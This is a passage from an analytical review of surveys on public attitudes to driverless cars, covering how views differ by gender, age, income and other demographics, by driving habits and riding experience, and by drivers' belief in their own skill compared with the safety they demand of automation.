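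Differences in men's and women's circumstances also explain part of the European gap. Adjusting for age, full-time work, children, income, education, city living, distance driven and use of driver assistance cut the overall gap from 0.17 to 0.06. In the four countries with a clear gap, it fell by about half, from 0.30 to 0.16, though a clear gap remained. It therefore seems wrong to describe these changes as small and to think such differences are unlikely to cause the gap, as Torrao and colleagues do.

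Meta-analyses have so far been more informative about attitudes than about gender. *What drives people to use automated vehicles?* combines 36 studies and identifies trust as an important factor in acceptance. If women trust the cars less than men do, they would therefore be less likely to accept them, but the model doesn't explain why women would trust them less.

Distrust of the people who build the technology may also contribute to the gender gap. Axios quotes Meredith Broussard, a professor at New York University, who suggests that the designers of self-driving cars are mostly male and haven't asked for women's input. In Pew's survey, 22% of women and 33% of men thought that AI designers took women's views into account at least somewhat well. Nobody seems to have tested whether this belief affects opinions of driverless cars.

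### Age

Older Americans favour human drivers more in both polls. In Gallup's, 42% of people aged 65 and over said that all-human roads would be safest, compared with 28% of adults under 30. In YouGov's, 76% of the older group and 60% of the younger said a car driven by an average person was safer to ride in now. Few people of any age chose the driverless car (5% to 11%), but younger people were more likely to see no difference (19% of those under 30, compared with 6% of those 65 and over). An earlier Pew Research Center survey asked a broader question and also found older people more negative, with 53% of those aged 50 and over calling the widespread use of driverless cars a bad idea for society.

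Rafe and Das's direct coefficient for age is compatible with this, although it is indistinguishable from zero (0.017 per age group, with a range from −0.013 to 0.046). The coefficient compares older and younger people who like AI equally. Older people like AI less on average, so the raw answers could still show a large age gap.

Here, however, age's indirect effect through attitude to AI is too small to produce a large gap. It adds −0.025 per age group, which brings the total effect of age to −0.008 per group, or about −0.02 between the youngest and oldest groups. Allowing for sampling error, that difference could be anywhere from about −0.12 to +0.07. General attitude to AI therefore can't fully explain why the regression and the polls disagree.

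The other controls probably contribute. A 75-year-old who uses AI and the internet as much as a typical 25-year-old is unusual, and may well be more open to driverless cars than most people that age. Comparing people like this removes many of the differences that make the average older person more sceptical. Pew's question may also have produced a smaller age gap even before the controls were applied, because it compared AI with professional drivers and did not mention safety.

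Among European drivers, age still predicted willingness to use a Level 3 car after similar adjustments for income, education and driving habits. Torrao and colleagues found that willingness was about 0.01 points lower for each additional year of age, or about 0.4 points over 40 years, though rounding means the 40-year difference could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6. They did not adjust for attitudes to AI or how often people used it. Their question was about using a car, so the comparison with Rafe and Das is loose, but it fits the idea that age affects views partly through familiarity and general attitudes.

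Rafe and Das's result means that age adds very little to a prediction of someone's answer once their attitudes to AI, use of AI and the other measured factors are known. 25-year-olds and 75-year-olds can still differ, and the result doesn't show that changing older people's attitudes to AI would close the gap. A single survey also can't show whether people become warier as they age or whether today's older generation has always been warier.

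The age gap in YouGov's poll also disappears when the question is about 50 years from now. In both the youngest and the oldest group, 26% chose the driverless car, while 35% of the youngest and 36% of the oldest chose the average person. Older people were, if anything, more confident that the technology would improve. Among those 65 and over, 60% expected driverless cars to be safer in 50 years than they are now, compared with 47% of those under 30.

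Part of the present-day age gap comes from older people's greater trust in human drivers. In the oldest group, 88% would feel safe as a passenger with a human driver, compared with 77% of the youngest. The difference is larger for driverless cars, in which 14% of the oldest group and 40% of the youngest would feel safe.

### Income

Answers differed more by income than by any other factor in Gallup's poll, but they hardly differed by income on YouGov's main question. According to James, 48% of lower-income adults, 37% of middle-income adults and 22% of higher-income adults told Gallup that roads would be safest with only human-operated vehicles. When YouGov asked which car was safer to ride in now, 64%, 69% and 65% of people in its three income bands chose the one driven by the average person.

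Gallup's answer options probably explain much of the contrast. Suppose a warehouse worker and a lawyer both think an average driver is safer than a robotaxi today, but the worker wants no driverless cars on the road and the lawyer thinks a few would help. They would give YouGov the same answer, but in Gallup's poll the worker would choose "all human-operated" and the lawyer would choose "mostly human-operated". If we count only the "all" answers, the two seem further apart than they do in YouGov's poll.

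In YouGov's own poll, income affected how unsafe people would feel as passengers in a driverless car more than whether they would feel unsafe at all. In the lowest income band, 64% would feel unsafe, compared with 52% in the highest, a gap of 12 points. The gap was 21 points for feeling *very* unsafe (39% compared with 18%). Higher-income people were more likely to say "somewhat unsafe".

The time frame in the question also matters. One YouGov question used "currently", which limited it to today's cars, while Gallup asked what would make roads safest without that limit. When YouGov asked about 50 years from now, 44% of the highest income band and 22% of the lowest chose the driverless car. Higher-income people were also more likely to say that driverless cars would be safer in 50 years than now (69%, compared with 38% of the lowest band).

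Answers differ by income when the question is about roads in general instead of one ride. In YouGov's poll, 40% of people in the highest income band expected driverless cars to improve road safety, compared with 23% in the lowest. The two polls therefore conflict less than they seem to. Richer Americans are about as likely as poorer ones to prefer an average human driver today, but more optimistic about what driverless cars could do for the roads.

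Even on the question about riding now, 14% of people with family incomes of $100,000 or more chose the driverless car, compared with 6% in each of the other income bands. The margin of error on that 8-point gap is about 6 points. The share choosing the average person was not correspondingly lower in the highest band because slightly fewer people there answered "no difference" or "not sure".

Rafe and Das's income coefficient is in the same direction but small. The rating rises by 0.018 points per income step, with a range from 0.007 to 0.029. Pew Research Center's codebook contains two income scales that run in opposite directions, one with three groups starting with the richest and one with nine starting with the poorest. Rafe and Das's standardised coefficient implies that incomes had a standard deviation of about three steps, which is impossible with three groups, so they must have used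 a longer scale. The positive coefficient therefore almost certainly means that richer people rate AI driving more highly. Over eight steps, the difference is 0.14 points, or 0.16 including the indirect effect through attitudes to AI. This is about half the gender difference.

The difference may be smaller in the regression than in Gallup's survey because the regression holds education and other factors equal. Among European drivers, willingness to use a Level 3 car didn't rise steadily with income. Torrao and colleagues found that, compared with people with low incomes, those with medium incomes scored 0.15 points higher and those with high incomes scored 0.11 points higher.

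People with less money may also have different reasons for disliking driverless cars. In the late-2021 Pew survey that HealthDay describes, nearly 46% of Americans expected the cars to widen the gap between people with higher and lower incomes, and about 6% expected them to narrow it. People who expect to lose out from a technology may be less likely to call it safe. To test this, researchers would need to compare the safety answers of people at the same income level who do and don't expect to lose out.

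### Education, place of residence, race and politics

College graduates are more favourable to driverless cars in the polls, but education seems to matter less once other factors are held constant. Gallup found that 41% of people without a degree thought roads with only human drivers would be safest, compared with 26% of graduates. In YouGov's question about riding now, the difference was only 5 points, within the margin of error of about 8. In its 50-year question, 38% of graduates and 25% of non-graduates chose the driverless car. Rafe and Das estimate a direct coefficient of −0.037 for education, with a range that just includes zero, and a total difference of only 0.10 points between graduates and people with no more than a high school education. The European study found a larger difference, with higher education adding 0.24 points to willingness to use a Level 3 car.

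Rural Americans are the most sceptical, but suburban Americans don't always fall between rural and urban Americans. In Gallup's poll, 43% of rural, 36% of urban and 26% of suburban residents preferred roads with only human drivers. An earlier YouGov poll, *Americans warm to driverless cars though skepticism remains*, found that 82% of rural, 74% of suburban and 63% of urban residents were worried about driverless cars. Rafe and Das's coefficient of −0.045 is based on the assumption that the step from city to suburb is the same as the step from suburb to countryside, which fits YouGov's figures well but not Gallup's.

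Treating categories as a scale is a worse problem for race. Pew's codebook numbers White people 1, Black people 2, Hispanic people 3 and others 4, but these numbers are only labels. Rafe and Das report a single race coefficient of 0.049, which treats the difference between White and Black respondents as equal to that between Black and Hispanic respondents. The coefficient probably reflects lower ratings among White respondents than among the others combined, but we can't tell from it how any particular group differs. A separate coefficient for each group would have avoided this. In YouGov's poll, 67% of White, 64% of Black and 60% of Hispanic respondents called the average person's car safer now. With only 147 Black and 167 Hispanic respondents, those gaps could easily be due to chance.

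The same mistake makes the coefficient for region, 0.003, nearly meaningless, because a straight line through four arbitrarily numbered regions could easily miss differences between them. In YouGov's poll, for example, the share choosing the average person was 76% in the Northeast, 60% in the Midwest, 67% in the South and 61% in the West.

Party makes very little difference to the safety comparison. Among Democrats, 66% chose the average person and 9% chose the driverless car, compared with 68% and 8% of Republicans. Rafe and Das also found no clear direct effect of ideology, although liberals were more favourable to AI in general, which raises their predicted rating slightly. The parties differed more on regulation, with 76% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans in YouGov's poll saying that driverless cars should be more regulated.

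## Driving habits and first-hand experience of driverless cars

There is only weak evidence that people who drive every day are more sceptical of driverless cars than people who rarely drive, although they would have to change more of their routine. Views differ much more between people who have ridden in a driverless car and people who haven't, but much of that difference may exist because the first people to ride are those who were already willing to.

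### How much people drive, and how

Rafe and Das measured driving frequency on a six-step scale from never to daily and found no link with general attitude to AI. The coefficient was −0.002 per step (range −0.021 to 0.018). Even at the ends of that range, a daily driver and an otherwise similar non-driver would differ by about 0.1, less than half the gap between men and women (0.24). Driving frequency also did not detectably change the link between local driving concern and AI attitude.

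These results don't settle whether frequent drivers rate AI driving lower, because Rafe and Das left driving frequency out of the equation that predicts the rating. Someone who likes AI as much as anyone else could still conclude from years of commuting that it can't handle the roads they drive. The frequency scale also doesn't separate daily drivers by how much they drive, so a courier and a parent on the school run both count as daily drivers. Rafe and Das also report one set of results for a "high" frequency of 6.59, which is above the scale's maximum of 6.

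Tennant, Stares and Howard (2019), in *Public discomfort at the prospect of autonomous vehicles*, used a finer measure, distance driven, and found no notable difference either. In 2016 they surveyed 11,827 licensed drivers from an online panel in 11 European countries, with funding from the tyre company Goodyear. They scored each person's view of driverless cars from 1 to 5, combining answers about using one and driving alongside one. Their regressions control for enjoyment of driving, which could hide part of any difference, since people who enjoy driving may well drive more.

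In all 11 countries, people who enjoyed driving more tended to view driverless cars less favourably. Each extra point on a five-point enjoyment scale was associated with a score about 0.15 lower in Belgium and 0.09 lower in Poland. In Belgium, that is a difference of 0.6 points between people who enjoy driving least and most, or nearly one standard deviation. This may not reflect a judgement about safety, since someone who loves driving could accept that a computer would crash less often and still hate the idea of being a passenger.

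Tennant and colleagues also found that drivers who care about courtesy and cooperation on the road viewed driverless cars less favourably in eight of the 11 countries. Drivers who had advanced technology in their cars, or wanted it, were more favourable in all 11. But that measure combines having the features with wanting them, so it can't show that using driver assistance makes people more favourable.

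In another questionnaire study, *Sharing roads with automated vehicles*, drivers who spent more time on the road were more willing to share it with driverless cars. Drivers and cyclists with a riskier profile were less willing than safer ones. However, in a British survey by Hulse, Xie and Galea (2018), *Perceptions of Autonomous Vehicles*, people's readiness to take risks such as speeding or crossing against the signal had almost no correlation with how risky they thought driverless cars were (−0.01 for passengers and −0.04 for pedestrians). There was also no clear difference in general attitudes between licence holders, 20% of whom were fully positive, and other people, at 21%, although only about 140 people in the sample had no driving licence.

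*Perceived benefits and constraints in vehicle automation* (Lijarcio, Useche and colleagues, 2019) reports survey data from 1,205 drivers in Spain, including their crashes in the previous three years, how long they had held a licence, and how often and how far they drove. It does not interpret the data, but its figures by age are a rough guide to the effect of long experience. On a safety score from 5 to 25, where 15 is neutral, drivers under 25 gave driverless cars an average of 12.7 and those aged 46 to 55 gave them 13.6. This is the opposite of what we would expect if driving experience made people distrust the cars, though the two groups also differ in many other ways.

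The Spanish drivers' answers depended far more on the state they imagined themselves in. On a five-point scale, their average agreement was 2.63 that they would prefer a driverless car on city streets and 3.72 that they would prefer one when tired. Questions that compare the car with "you" or "an average person" usually don't specify the driver's condition, and most respondents probably picture someone awake and sober.

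Kaufman, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Trust In Autonomous Vehicles*, compared driving habits with many other possible predictors of trust. They surveyed 1,457 young adults, most of them at one American university, about their driving style (43 questions), driving frequency, recent collisions, personality, politics, and the risks and benefits they saw in driverless cars. They then trained machine-learning models to sort people into high and low trust. The best model using 130 factors was 85.8% accurate, on a measure where guessing scores 50%. With only the perceived risks and benefits, accuracy was 84.6%, so driving habits and all the other factors together added about one percentage point.

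Driving habits could still matter by shaping which risks people see, but driving style was not among the strongest predictors when Kaufman and colleagues removed the risks and benefits from their model. Accuracy fell to 73.8%, and the strongest remaining predictors were trust in technology companies, carmakers and government, and beliefs about whether the cars are feasible and what they are for.

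This is reasonable evidence against a large effect of driving style among students, but weaker evidence about anyone else. The participants' average age was under 21, so few had driven for long. Perceived risks and benefits also predicted trust partly because the trust score itself includes whether people think the cars are dangerous.

### On foot and on a bicycle

In 2016, Hulse and colleagues recruited 925 UK residents, mainly through websites and social media, and asked them to rate the risk of an accident in heavy traffic from several points of view, on a scale of 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). They weighted the answers by gender.

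| Point of view | Human-driven cars | Driverless cars | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger, everyone | 2.90 | 3.18 | +0.28 |
| Passenger, men | 2.73 | 2.79 | +0.06 |
| Passenger, women | 3.06 | 3.54 | +0.48 |
| Pedestrian, everyone | 3.52 | 3.20 | −0.32 |
| Pedestrian, men | 3.34 | 2.77 | −0.57 |
| Pedestrian, women | 3.70 | 3.61 | −0.09 |

On average, people thought driverless cars were riskier than human-driven ones for passengers but less risky for pedestrians. They rated the risk of driverless cars nearly the same from both points of view, but rated human-driven cars much riskier when they imagined being on foot. YouGov's American polls showed the same pattern a decade later.

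Men and women differed widely, which the averages don't show. Men saw almost no extra risk in being a driverless car's passenger and a clear benefit in walking near one, while women saw a clear extra risk as passengers and hardly any benefit as pedestrians. The overall preference for driverless cars when on foot therefore came mostly from men, at least in this sample.

Rafe and Das misread the study by Hulse and colleagues when they cite it as showing that pedestrians and cyclists view driverless cars more favourably than regular drivers do. The same people gave the ratings from every point of view. Hulse and colleagues also asked about the risk of cycling in general, not of cycling near driverless cars. People rated that risk at 5.20, higher than for any other way of travelling.

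In surveys that don't compare driverless cars with human drivers, pedestrians seem more worried about driverless cars than people in conventional cars are. *An acceptance divergence?* reports a survey of EU citizens in which 63% would be uncomfortable near driverless cars as pedestrians, and 63% as cyclists or scooter riders, compared with 55% as travellers in a conventional car. *Sharing roads with automated vehicles* also found pedestrians less willing than drivers or cyclists to share the road with them. People who aren't protected by a vehicle may be uneasy near any traffic, so these results are compatible with Hulse and colleagues' findings.

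Between a fifth and a quarter of Americans surveyed by Batur and Pendyala agreed that they would cross the road more readily in front of a self-driving car than one with a human driver, because the self-driving car is programmed to stop. This is about twice the 11% who chose the driverless car in YouGov's crosswalk question. Batur and Pendyala's statement includes a reason to agree with it, which probably raises the figure.

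#### Pittsburgh's cyclists and walkers

Uber began testing self-driving cars in Pittsburgh in September 2016. In 2017, the local cycling group Bike Pittsburgh ran its first survey asking people who walk and cycle how safe they felt around the cars. Respondents felt slightly more comfortable sharing the road with the test cars than with human drivers, according to the group's *AV Survey Results 2019* (2019). Many also reported close calls.

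By 2019, respondents felt much safer around the test cars than around human drivers. Ogungbire and Pulugurtha (2023), in *Does non-motorists' safety perception of autonomous vehicles vary across opinion change*, analysed the 726 complete responses to the second survey. Adding up the groups in their table shows that 62% felt safe around the test cars (4 or 5 on a five-point scale) and 15% felt unsafe (1 or 2). Around human drivers, 17% felt safe and 38% felt unsafe.

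These respondents chose to take part, so they can't be taken to represent the city or the country. Bike Pittsburgh first sent the 2017 survey to its donor-members. In 2019 it sought responses through its blog, website and email list, according to Western Pennsylvania Regional Data Center's *Autonomous Vehicle Survey of Bicyclists and Pedestrians*, and half of the people in the analysis were members. Members of a cycling group probably have a lower opinion of drivers than most people.

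Unlike a robotaxi, the test cars also had staff on board who could take over, so a cyclist who felt safe near one might have been relying on the person at the wheel. Cyclists may well be more favourable to driverless cars than other people, but confirming this would require cars with nobody in the driver's seat and a random sample of cyclists.

### How many Americans have ridden in one

In national surveys in 2026, 4% to 7% of American adults said they had ridden in a driverless car. In a University of Southern California (USC) survey of 1,280 Los Angeles County residents, 5% said they had used a driverless ride-hailing service in the past year, according to MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026).

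| Survey | Place and date | What counted as a yes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | US, May | Answering "I already have" when asked about wanting to ride | 4% |
| Bishop (Pew) | US, February | "Do you ever ride in a driverless car" | 5% |
| Batur and Pendyala | US, February–March | "Have you ridden in an autonomous vehicle?" | 7% |
| MyNewsLA (USC) | Los Angeles County, February–May | Using a driverless ride-hailing service in the past year | 5% |

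Chance could explain why YouGov's figure differs from Pew's, but probably not why Batur and Pendyala's does. The margin of error in Pew Research Center (2026) is 1.6 points, which shrinks to about 0.7 for an answer of 5%. The type of panel doesn't explain the spread well, since YouGov's panel produced the lowest figure even though it is opt-in and might be expected to attract technology enthusiasts. Batur and Pendyala don't say how they recruited their sample.

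Question wording is a better explanation. Bishop reports the Pew result as the share who have taken a ride, but Pew asked whether people "ever ride", and someone who had taken one robotaxi ride on holiday could reasonably say no. Pew also explained that a driverless car "drives itself without a driver", which should exclude rides in a friend's Tesla. Batur and Pendyala's question uses the vaguer term "autonomous vehicle". They asked it only of people who said they had seen one, but someone who mistakes driver assistance for a driverless car could have said yes to that as well.

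Even slight confusion among respondents can distort a figure this small. If 5% of adults have ridden in a driverless car and 2% of the rest wrongly say they have, about 7% will report having done so, and more than a quarter of those reports will be false. An error rate of 2% is plausible, since 42% of vehicle owners in JD Power's survey failed to identify full automation correctly.

The Los Angeles result suggests that even 5% may be too high for the whole country. Only 5% of county residents had used a driverless service in the past year, although Waymo serves much of the city. Most Americans live nowhere near a robotaxi, so the share who have ridden in one is probably lower nationally, even counting older rides and trips to other cities.

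The number of rides also makes the estimates look high. The United States has about 270 million adults, so 5% is more than 13 million people and 7% about 19 million. Even at its September 2026 pace of about 500,000 rides a week, Waymo would need six months to provide 13 million rides, and many of them would go to regular customers. This check is rough because some rides carry several people and other companies also run robotaxis.

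### What riders think, and why they might think it

People who have ridden in a driverless car are far more comfortable with them than people who haven't. Bishop reports that 40% of riders in Pew's survey would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one, compared with 5% of non-riders. The sample included only about 250 riders, so the 40% has a margin of error of about 7 points. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, 72% of riders and 21% of non-riders would be at least somewhat comfortable riding alone. Riders were also about three times as likely as non-riders to be comfortable walking, cycling or driving near the cars.

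Batur and Pendyala write that nothing matters more for comfort than first-hand experience. Riding is the best predictor they report, but riders already differed from non-riders in age, education, income and gender. Among adults aged 25 to 44, 12.8% had ridden in a driverless car, compared with 1.1% of those aged 65 and over. The figures were 18.1% for people with graduate degrees and 3.1% for those with some college or an associate degree; 12.6% for the highest-income households and 3.4% for the lowest; and 10.2% for men and 4.1% for women.

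Selection alone could explain the gap in comfort only if comfortable people were nearly eight times as likely as others to ride, according to a rough calculation from their figures. Of every 1,000 adults, about 70 have ridden, and 50 of those are comfortable. Of the 930 who haven't ridden, about 195 are comfortable. If riding changed nobody's mind, 50 of the 245 comfortable people went on to ride (20%), compared with 20 of the 755 others (2.6%).

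That difference is big but believable, because the younger group was more than ten times as likely to have ridden as the oldest, and comfort should influence the decision to ride more directly than age does. Selection could therefore produce the whole gap. The figures are also compatible with a large effect of riding, because nobody recorded how these people felt before their first trip.

Riders were about three times as likely as non-riders to trust AI-powered transport as more reliable, but just as likely to want manual control if something went wrong. About three-quarters of Americans want that control. Even people convinced by a ride that the car drives better than they do might want an override, since having one has no downside for a passenger, although they might be expected to care less about it.

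The riders' answers are also weak evidence of how sceptics would react, because most people who have ridden chose to, and many were probably keen already. A nervous person might find the same trip reassuring, or might stay anxious throughout.

### Before-and-after evidence

Measuring opinion before and after a ride avoids part of this problem, because it compares each person with their earlier self. *Shifting Perceptions and Emotional Responses to Autonomous Vehicles Using Simulated Experiences* did this in Spain with a simulated ride. The researchers used a media campaign to recruit 58 licensed drivers aged 18 to 30 or 50 to 65. They told participants to imagine that a self-driving car was taking them to a café. Each participant then sat in a vibrating cockpit and watched a 12-minute recording of a 4-kilometre drive on three screens.

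Before and after the drive, participants picked words they associated with "autonomous vehicle" from a list of 34. Earlier research had rated how positive and how emotionally arousing each word was. The task was meant to detect feelings that people might not admit to, or notice, when asked directly.

After the simulation, people chose more words, and the words were calmer on average (p = 0.014). They were also slightly more positive, by about 0.2 standard deviations, but the margin of error was nearly 0.3 (p = 0.099). The sample of 58 was too small to distinguish no change in positivity from a moderate improvement.

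The researchers write in the paper's summary that the simulation improved understanding, but their results can't show this because they asked about knowledge only before the drive. They asked about trust, relaxation and the urge to grab the wheel only afterwards, so those answers can't show a change either.

The study also had no control group, which matters because people's answers can shift without a ride. Tennant and colleagues asked their 11,827 drivers the same two questions near the start and at the end of an ordinary survey. On a seven-point scale, average comfort with using a driverless car rose from 3.54 to 3.74, and comfort with driving alongside one rose from 3.71 to 3.98. Thinking about the subject for a while seems to have made the drivers more comfortable. In the Spanish study, people may have chosen calmer words the second time only because they had settled into the laboratory.

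People watching a recording also can't be hurt, which is the most important difference from a real ride when judging safety. Those who answered a media appeal to try an autonomous car were probably more curious than average. Researchers have run field experiments with real automated vehicles, including one by Xu and colleagues (2018) that Rafe and Das cite. According to Rafe and Das, these experiments measure acceptance through features of the technology, without accounting for how dissatisfied people are with human driving. After such a ride, a person could be more willing to take another without changing their mind about whether driverless cars are safer than human drivers.

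### Seeing the cars without riding in them

Many more people see robotaxis than ride in them, so if seeing them on the street changed people's minds, it could affect public opinion more than riding in them does. There is little sign of such a change in Los Angeles County. In the USC survey, only 9% of residents considered driverless cars such as Waymo's safe from crashes, the lowest rating of any form of transport in the survey. USC's researchers note that residents may distrust the technology or the way other drivers will react to it.

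The same Los Angeles residents viewed driverless cars more favourably on crime. Overall, 23% said driverless rides were safe from harassment or crime, compared with 17% for Uber or Lyft rides with a driver. Among women, the figures were 21% and 13%. Some women may therefore choose a driverless car for personal safety even though they think it more likely to crash.

A survey of one county can't show whether its residents would have been even more sceptical without robotaxis. Comparing regions helps a little. In YouGov's May poll, Westerners were about as likely as Midwesterners to call the average person's car safer, even though Midwesterners have had far fewer chances to see a robotaxi.

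The Pittsburgh data gives more support to the idea that encountering driverless cars improves people's opinion of them. Penmetsa, Adanu and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptions and expectations of autonomous vehicles*, found that respondents who had interacted with the test cars were more positive about them, and recommended letting companies test on public roads so that more people could interact with them. Selection is probably a smaller problem here than with riders, because a cyclist doesn't choose which cars come past. It is still a problem, because people who are interested in the technology are more likely to recognise and remember a test car.

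Opinion in Pittsburgh barely improved as driverless cars became more common there, which suggests that encountering them does not have a strong effect. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Bike Pittsburgh survey* (2019) reported that the share of respondents who felt safe around the cars rose from just under 60% in 2017 to 61.4% in 2019, when more companies were testing them. However, the two surveys reached different people, and the death of Elaine Herzberg may have offset an improvement. An Uber test car hit her in March 2018 as she wheeled her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

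People who had encountered driverless cars first-hand were not clearly less likely to become more negative about them after news of that crash. In Ogungbire and Pulugurtha's figures, 36% of respondents said the crash had made them more negative about sharing the road with the cars. Of this group, 54% had cycled near a test car, compared with 55% of respondents whose opinion had not changed. The figures for encounters on foot were 59% and 65%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

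## Belief in one's own driving skill, blame, and the level of safety people demand

Someone could believe that driverless cars crash less often than the average driver and still prefer to drive, because few people consider themselves average drivers. In a study by Svenson, 70–90% of drivers said they drove better and less riskily than the average driver, according to *The hazards of perception*. AAA later found that 73% of US drivers considered themselves better than average, Business Insider reported. Bonnefon, in *Who’s Afraid of Driverless Cars?*, points out that most studies of this belief had fewer than 200 participants, but thinks that together they suggest drivers do tend to rate themselves above average.

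People's belief in their own driving skill seems to raise the standard they set for driverless cars. Nees (2019), in *Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)?*, asked US drivers online how safely they drove and how safe a self-driving car would have to be. Most wanted the car to be safer than they thought they were before they would feel reasonably safe riding in it, buy it (if cost and all else were equal) or allow it on public roads. The last is the most surprising, because people used their own driving as the standard for cars that would mostly replace other drivers. The Loh Down on Science, a radio programme, reports that the study surveyed 500 people and that they wanted the car to be as safe as the top 1% of human drivers, but it doesn't say which of the three judgements this applies to.

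### Most drivers can be safer than average

It is possible for 73% of drivers to be better than average, because a few very bad drivers can raise the average crash rate above most people's own rate. Suppose 90% of drivers have 0.8 crashes per million miles and the other 10% have 2.8. If everyone drives the same distance, the average is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 2.8 = 1.0, so 90% of drivers are safer than average.

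A driverless car with 0.9 crashes per million miles would do better than that average but worse than 90% of drivers, so it would be sensible for a careful driver to turn it down. At 0.2 crashes per million miles, the car would be safer than every driver. Rafe and Das go too far when they take Nees's result to mean that no automated system can credibly compete with people's view of their own driving. That view is a serious obstacle for a car slightly safer than average, but a much smaller one for a car several times safer.

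The effect on the roads as a whole depends on who switches. The table shows total crashes per million miles in the same example.

| Who switches | Driverless car at 0.9 | Driverless car at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Only the safer 90% | 1.09 | 0.46 |
| Only the riskier 10% | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Everyone | 0.90 | 0.20 |

The car with 0.9 crashes per million miles makes the roads safest if only the riskier drivers use it, and more dangerous if only the safer ones do. But riskier drivers would first have to recognise that they are riskier, which is hard to learn from experience. Over ten years of driving 13,000 miles a year, a safer driver has a 90% chance of having no crashes and a riskier one has a 69% chance. About 8% of drivers with no crashes in ten years would still be from the riskier group, compared with 10% of all drivers.

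### How accurately people judge their own driving

Asking people for their rank is a better test of whether they overrate themselves, because the average percentile has to be 50 however unevenly crashes are distributed. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) asked 896 Americans what percentage of US drivers they were safer than. The average answer was 72, and half of the respondents put themselves at 76 or higher. Respondents may have been somewhat safer than other drivers, but probably not by 22 percentile points, so they seem to have overrated themselves on average.

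In a larger survey, 1,745 people estimated what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove like them. The average answer was 63%, and only 7% of respondents put it below 10%. Everyone else could in theory be right, but only if that 7% crashed about ten times as often as the average driver and accounted for about 70% of all crashes.

Comparisons with measured driving suggest that people do know their own driving style to some extent. In *Self-Perception Versus Objective Driving Behavior*, Haselberger, Schick and Müller (2024) had 62 German drivers fill in a questionnaire about their habits and then drive a car fitted with sensors, mainly on rural roads. The answers correlated modestly with the measurements, mostly with how hard and how abruptly people accelerated. How they took bends varied a lot from person to person. The paper also cites an earlier study in which people who described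 themselves as reckless drove faster and spent more time over the speed limit.

However, a driver who knows his own style may still misjudge his skill, since he can know that he brakes late without knowing whether he brakes too late. *Primus inter pares effect in high schools* cites a study of driving-test candidates in Finland and the Netherlands, which found that those who failed had largely overestimated their ability. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if candidates' self-ratings are honest but imprecise, those who did badly enough to fail will mostly have rated themselves too high. Learners may also be worse judges than experienced drivers, as *Perceived invulnerability in traffic* reports that overconfidence is especially common among young and inexperienced drivers.

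### Preferring automation for other drivers

People also want less automation in their own cars than in everyone else's. Agarwal, De Freitas and colleagues (2024), in *Acceptance of Automated Vehicles Is Lower for Self than Others*, found this in a nationally representative sample of 580 Americans and again in a direct replication with 193. In the main sample, half of the participants chose a level of automation for themselves, from 0 to 5, and the other half chose one for other people. *We Think We're Better Drivers Than Autonomous Vehicles* gives the average choice for oneself as Level 2, at which the person still drives with some assistance, and for others as Level 3, at which the car takes over.

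In a second experiment, 803 participants rated their preference for riding in fully automated cars on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 40 for themselves and 52 for others. Agarwal and colleagues attributed the difference to people's higher opinion of their own driving, since participants judged the cars' abilities much the same in both cases. That explanation is plausible, but the experiment only measured people's opinion of their own driving and didn't try to change it. People might also prefer that strangers try a new technology first, or mind less if somebody else has an uncomfortable ride.

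Harvard Business School's article on the research, *A Major Roadblock for Autonomous Cars* (2024), reports that 77% of participants rated themselves better than automated vehicles, while 60% thought other people were worse. It is unclear whether "worse" means worse than the vehicles or worse than the participant. If the former, the 60% figure conflicts sharply with YouGov's polls, in which most Americans said a car driven by even an average person was safer than a driverless one.

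In those polls, people's belief that they drive better than average can explain only part of the preference for human drivers. When the question named the respondent as the driver, the share choosing the human rose by only 6 or 7 points, from about two-thirds. Most people who prefer human drivers don't think the cars match the average driver yet, so they don't need a high opinion of their own driving to prefer a human. Their view of their own driving would matter more if they came to believe that the cars had reached that level.

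### Safety thresholds in the United States

Shariff and colleagues surveyed 1,745 people to estimate how much safer than average self-driving cars would have to be for people to ride in them. A random half imagined self-driving cars from Uber and Lyft, while the other half imagined that the two companies had calculated safety levels for their human drivers. Everyone used a slider to show the smallest reduction in accidents, compared with an average driver, that would persuade them to take the ride. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than average.

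They expected the better-than-average belief and algorithm aversion to raise the thresholds. Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it performs at least as well as a person.

In the survey, people who thought they were more than 10% safer than the average driver had about a tenth of other respondents' odds of accepting a car that was 10% safer than average. (Odds are the share who accept divided by the share who don't.) For cars that were 50%, 75% or 90% safer, the odds were about a quarter as high among people who thought they were safer than the car as among everyone else. Some of this link may come from how people use sliders, since someone who drags one slider far to the right might do the same with the next. At the 75% and 90% levels, people were also less willing to ride in a self-driving car than with an equally safe human driver.

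In the survey of 896 people, respondents instead gave the percentage of US drivers that the car would have to be safer than. This scale let people admit to being worse than average, but the question was confusing. Shariff and colleagues first asked how much safer the car would have to be before people would *buy* one, and explained "50% safer" as halving the risk of death. On the slider, they then asked about *riding* in a car that was safer than a given percentage of drivers. Someone who wanted half as many deaths and someone who wanted a car safer than half of all drivers could both have chosen 50.

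Those two demands can be very different. In the example above, a car with 0.79 crashes per million miles would be safer than every human driver but would crash only 21% less often than average. Real crash rates vary more smoothly, but a high percentile can still require only a fairly modest reduction in crashes. Without knowing how much crash rates differ between drivers, it is hard to judge how extreme people's percentile answers are.

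#### Lowering people's opinion of themselves

In one experiment, Shariff and colleagues tried to change people's view of their own driving. They recruited 1,925 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They told half of them that people tend to believe they are better than average, using driving as one of the examples. This lowered the average self-rating from the 73rd percentile to the 61st.

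People who got this lesson demanded less of human drivers but not clearly less of self-driving cars. Overall, participants wanted a self-driving car to be at about the 79th percentile and a human driver at about the 68th. If belief in one's own skill were the main reason for demanding so much from the cars, lowering that belief by 12 points should have visibly reduced the demand. Some participants may have rated their own skill lower because they had just read about the bias, without changing their minds, but that would make it harder to explain why they relaxed their demands on human drivers.

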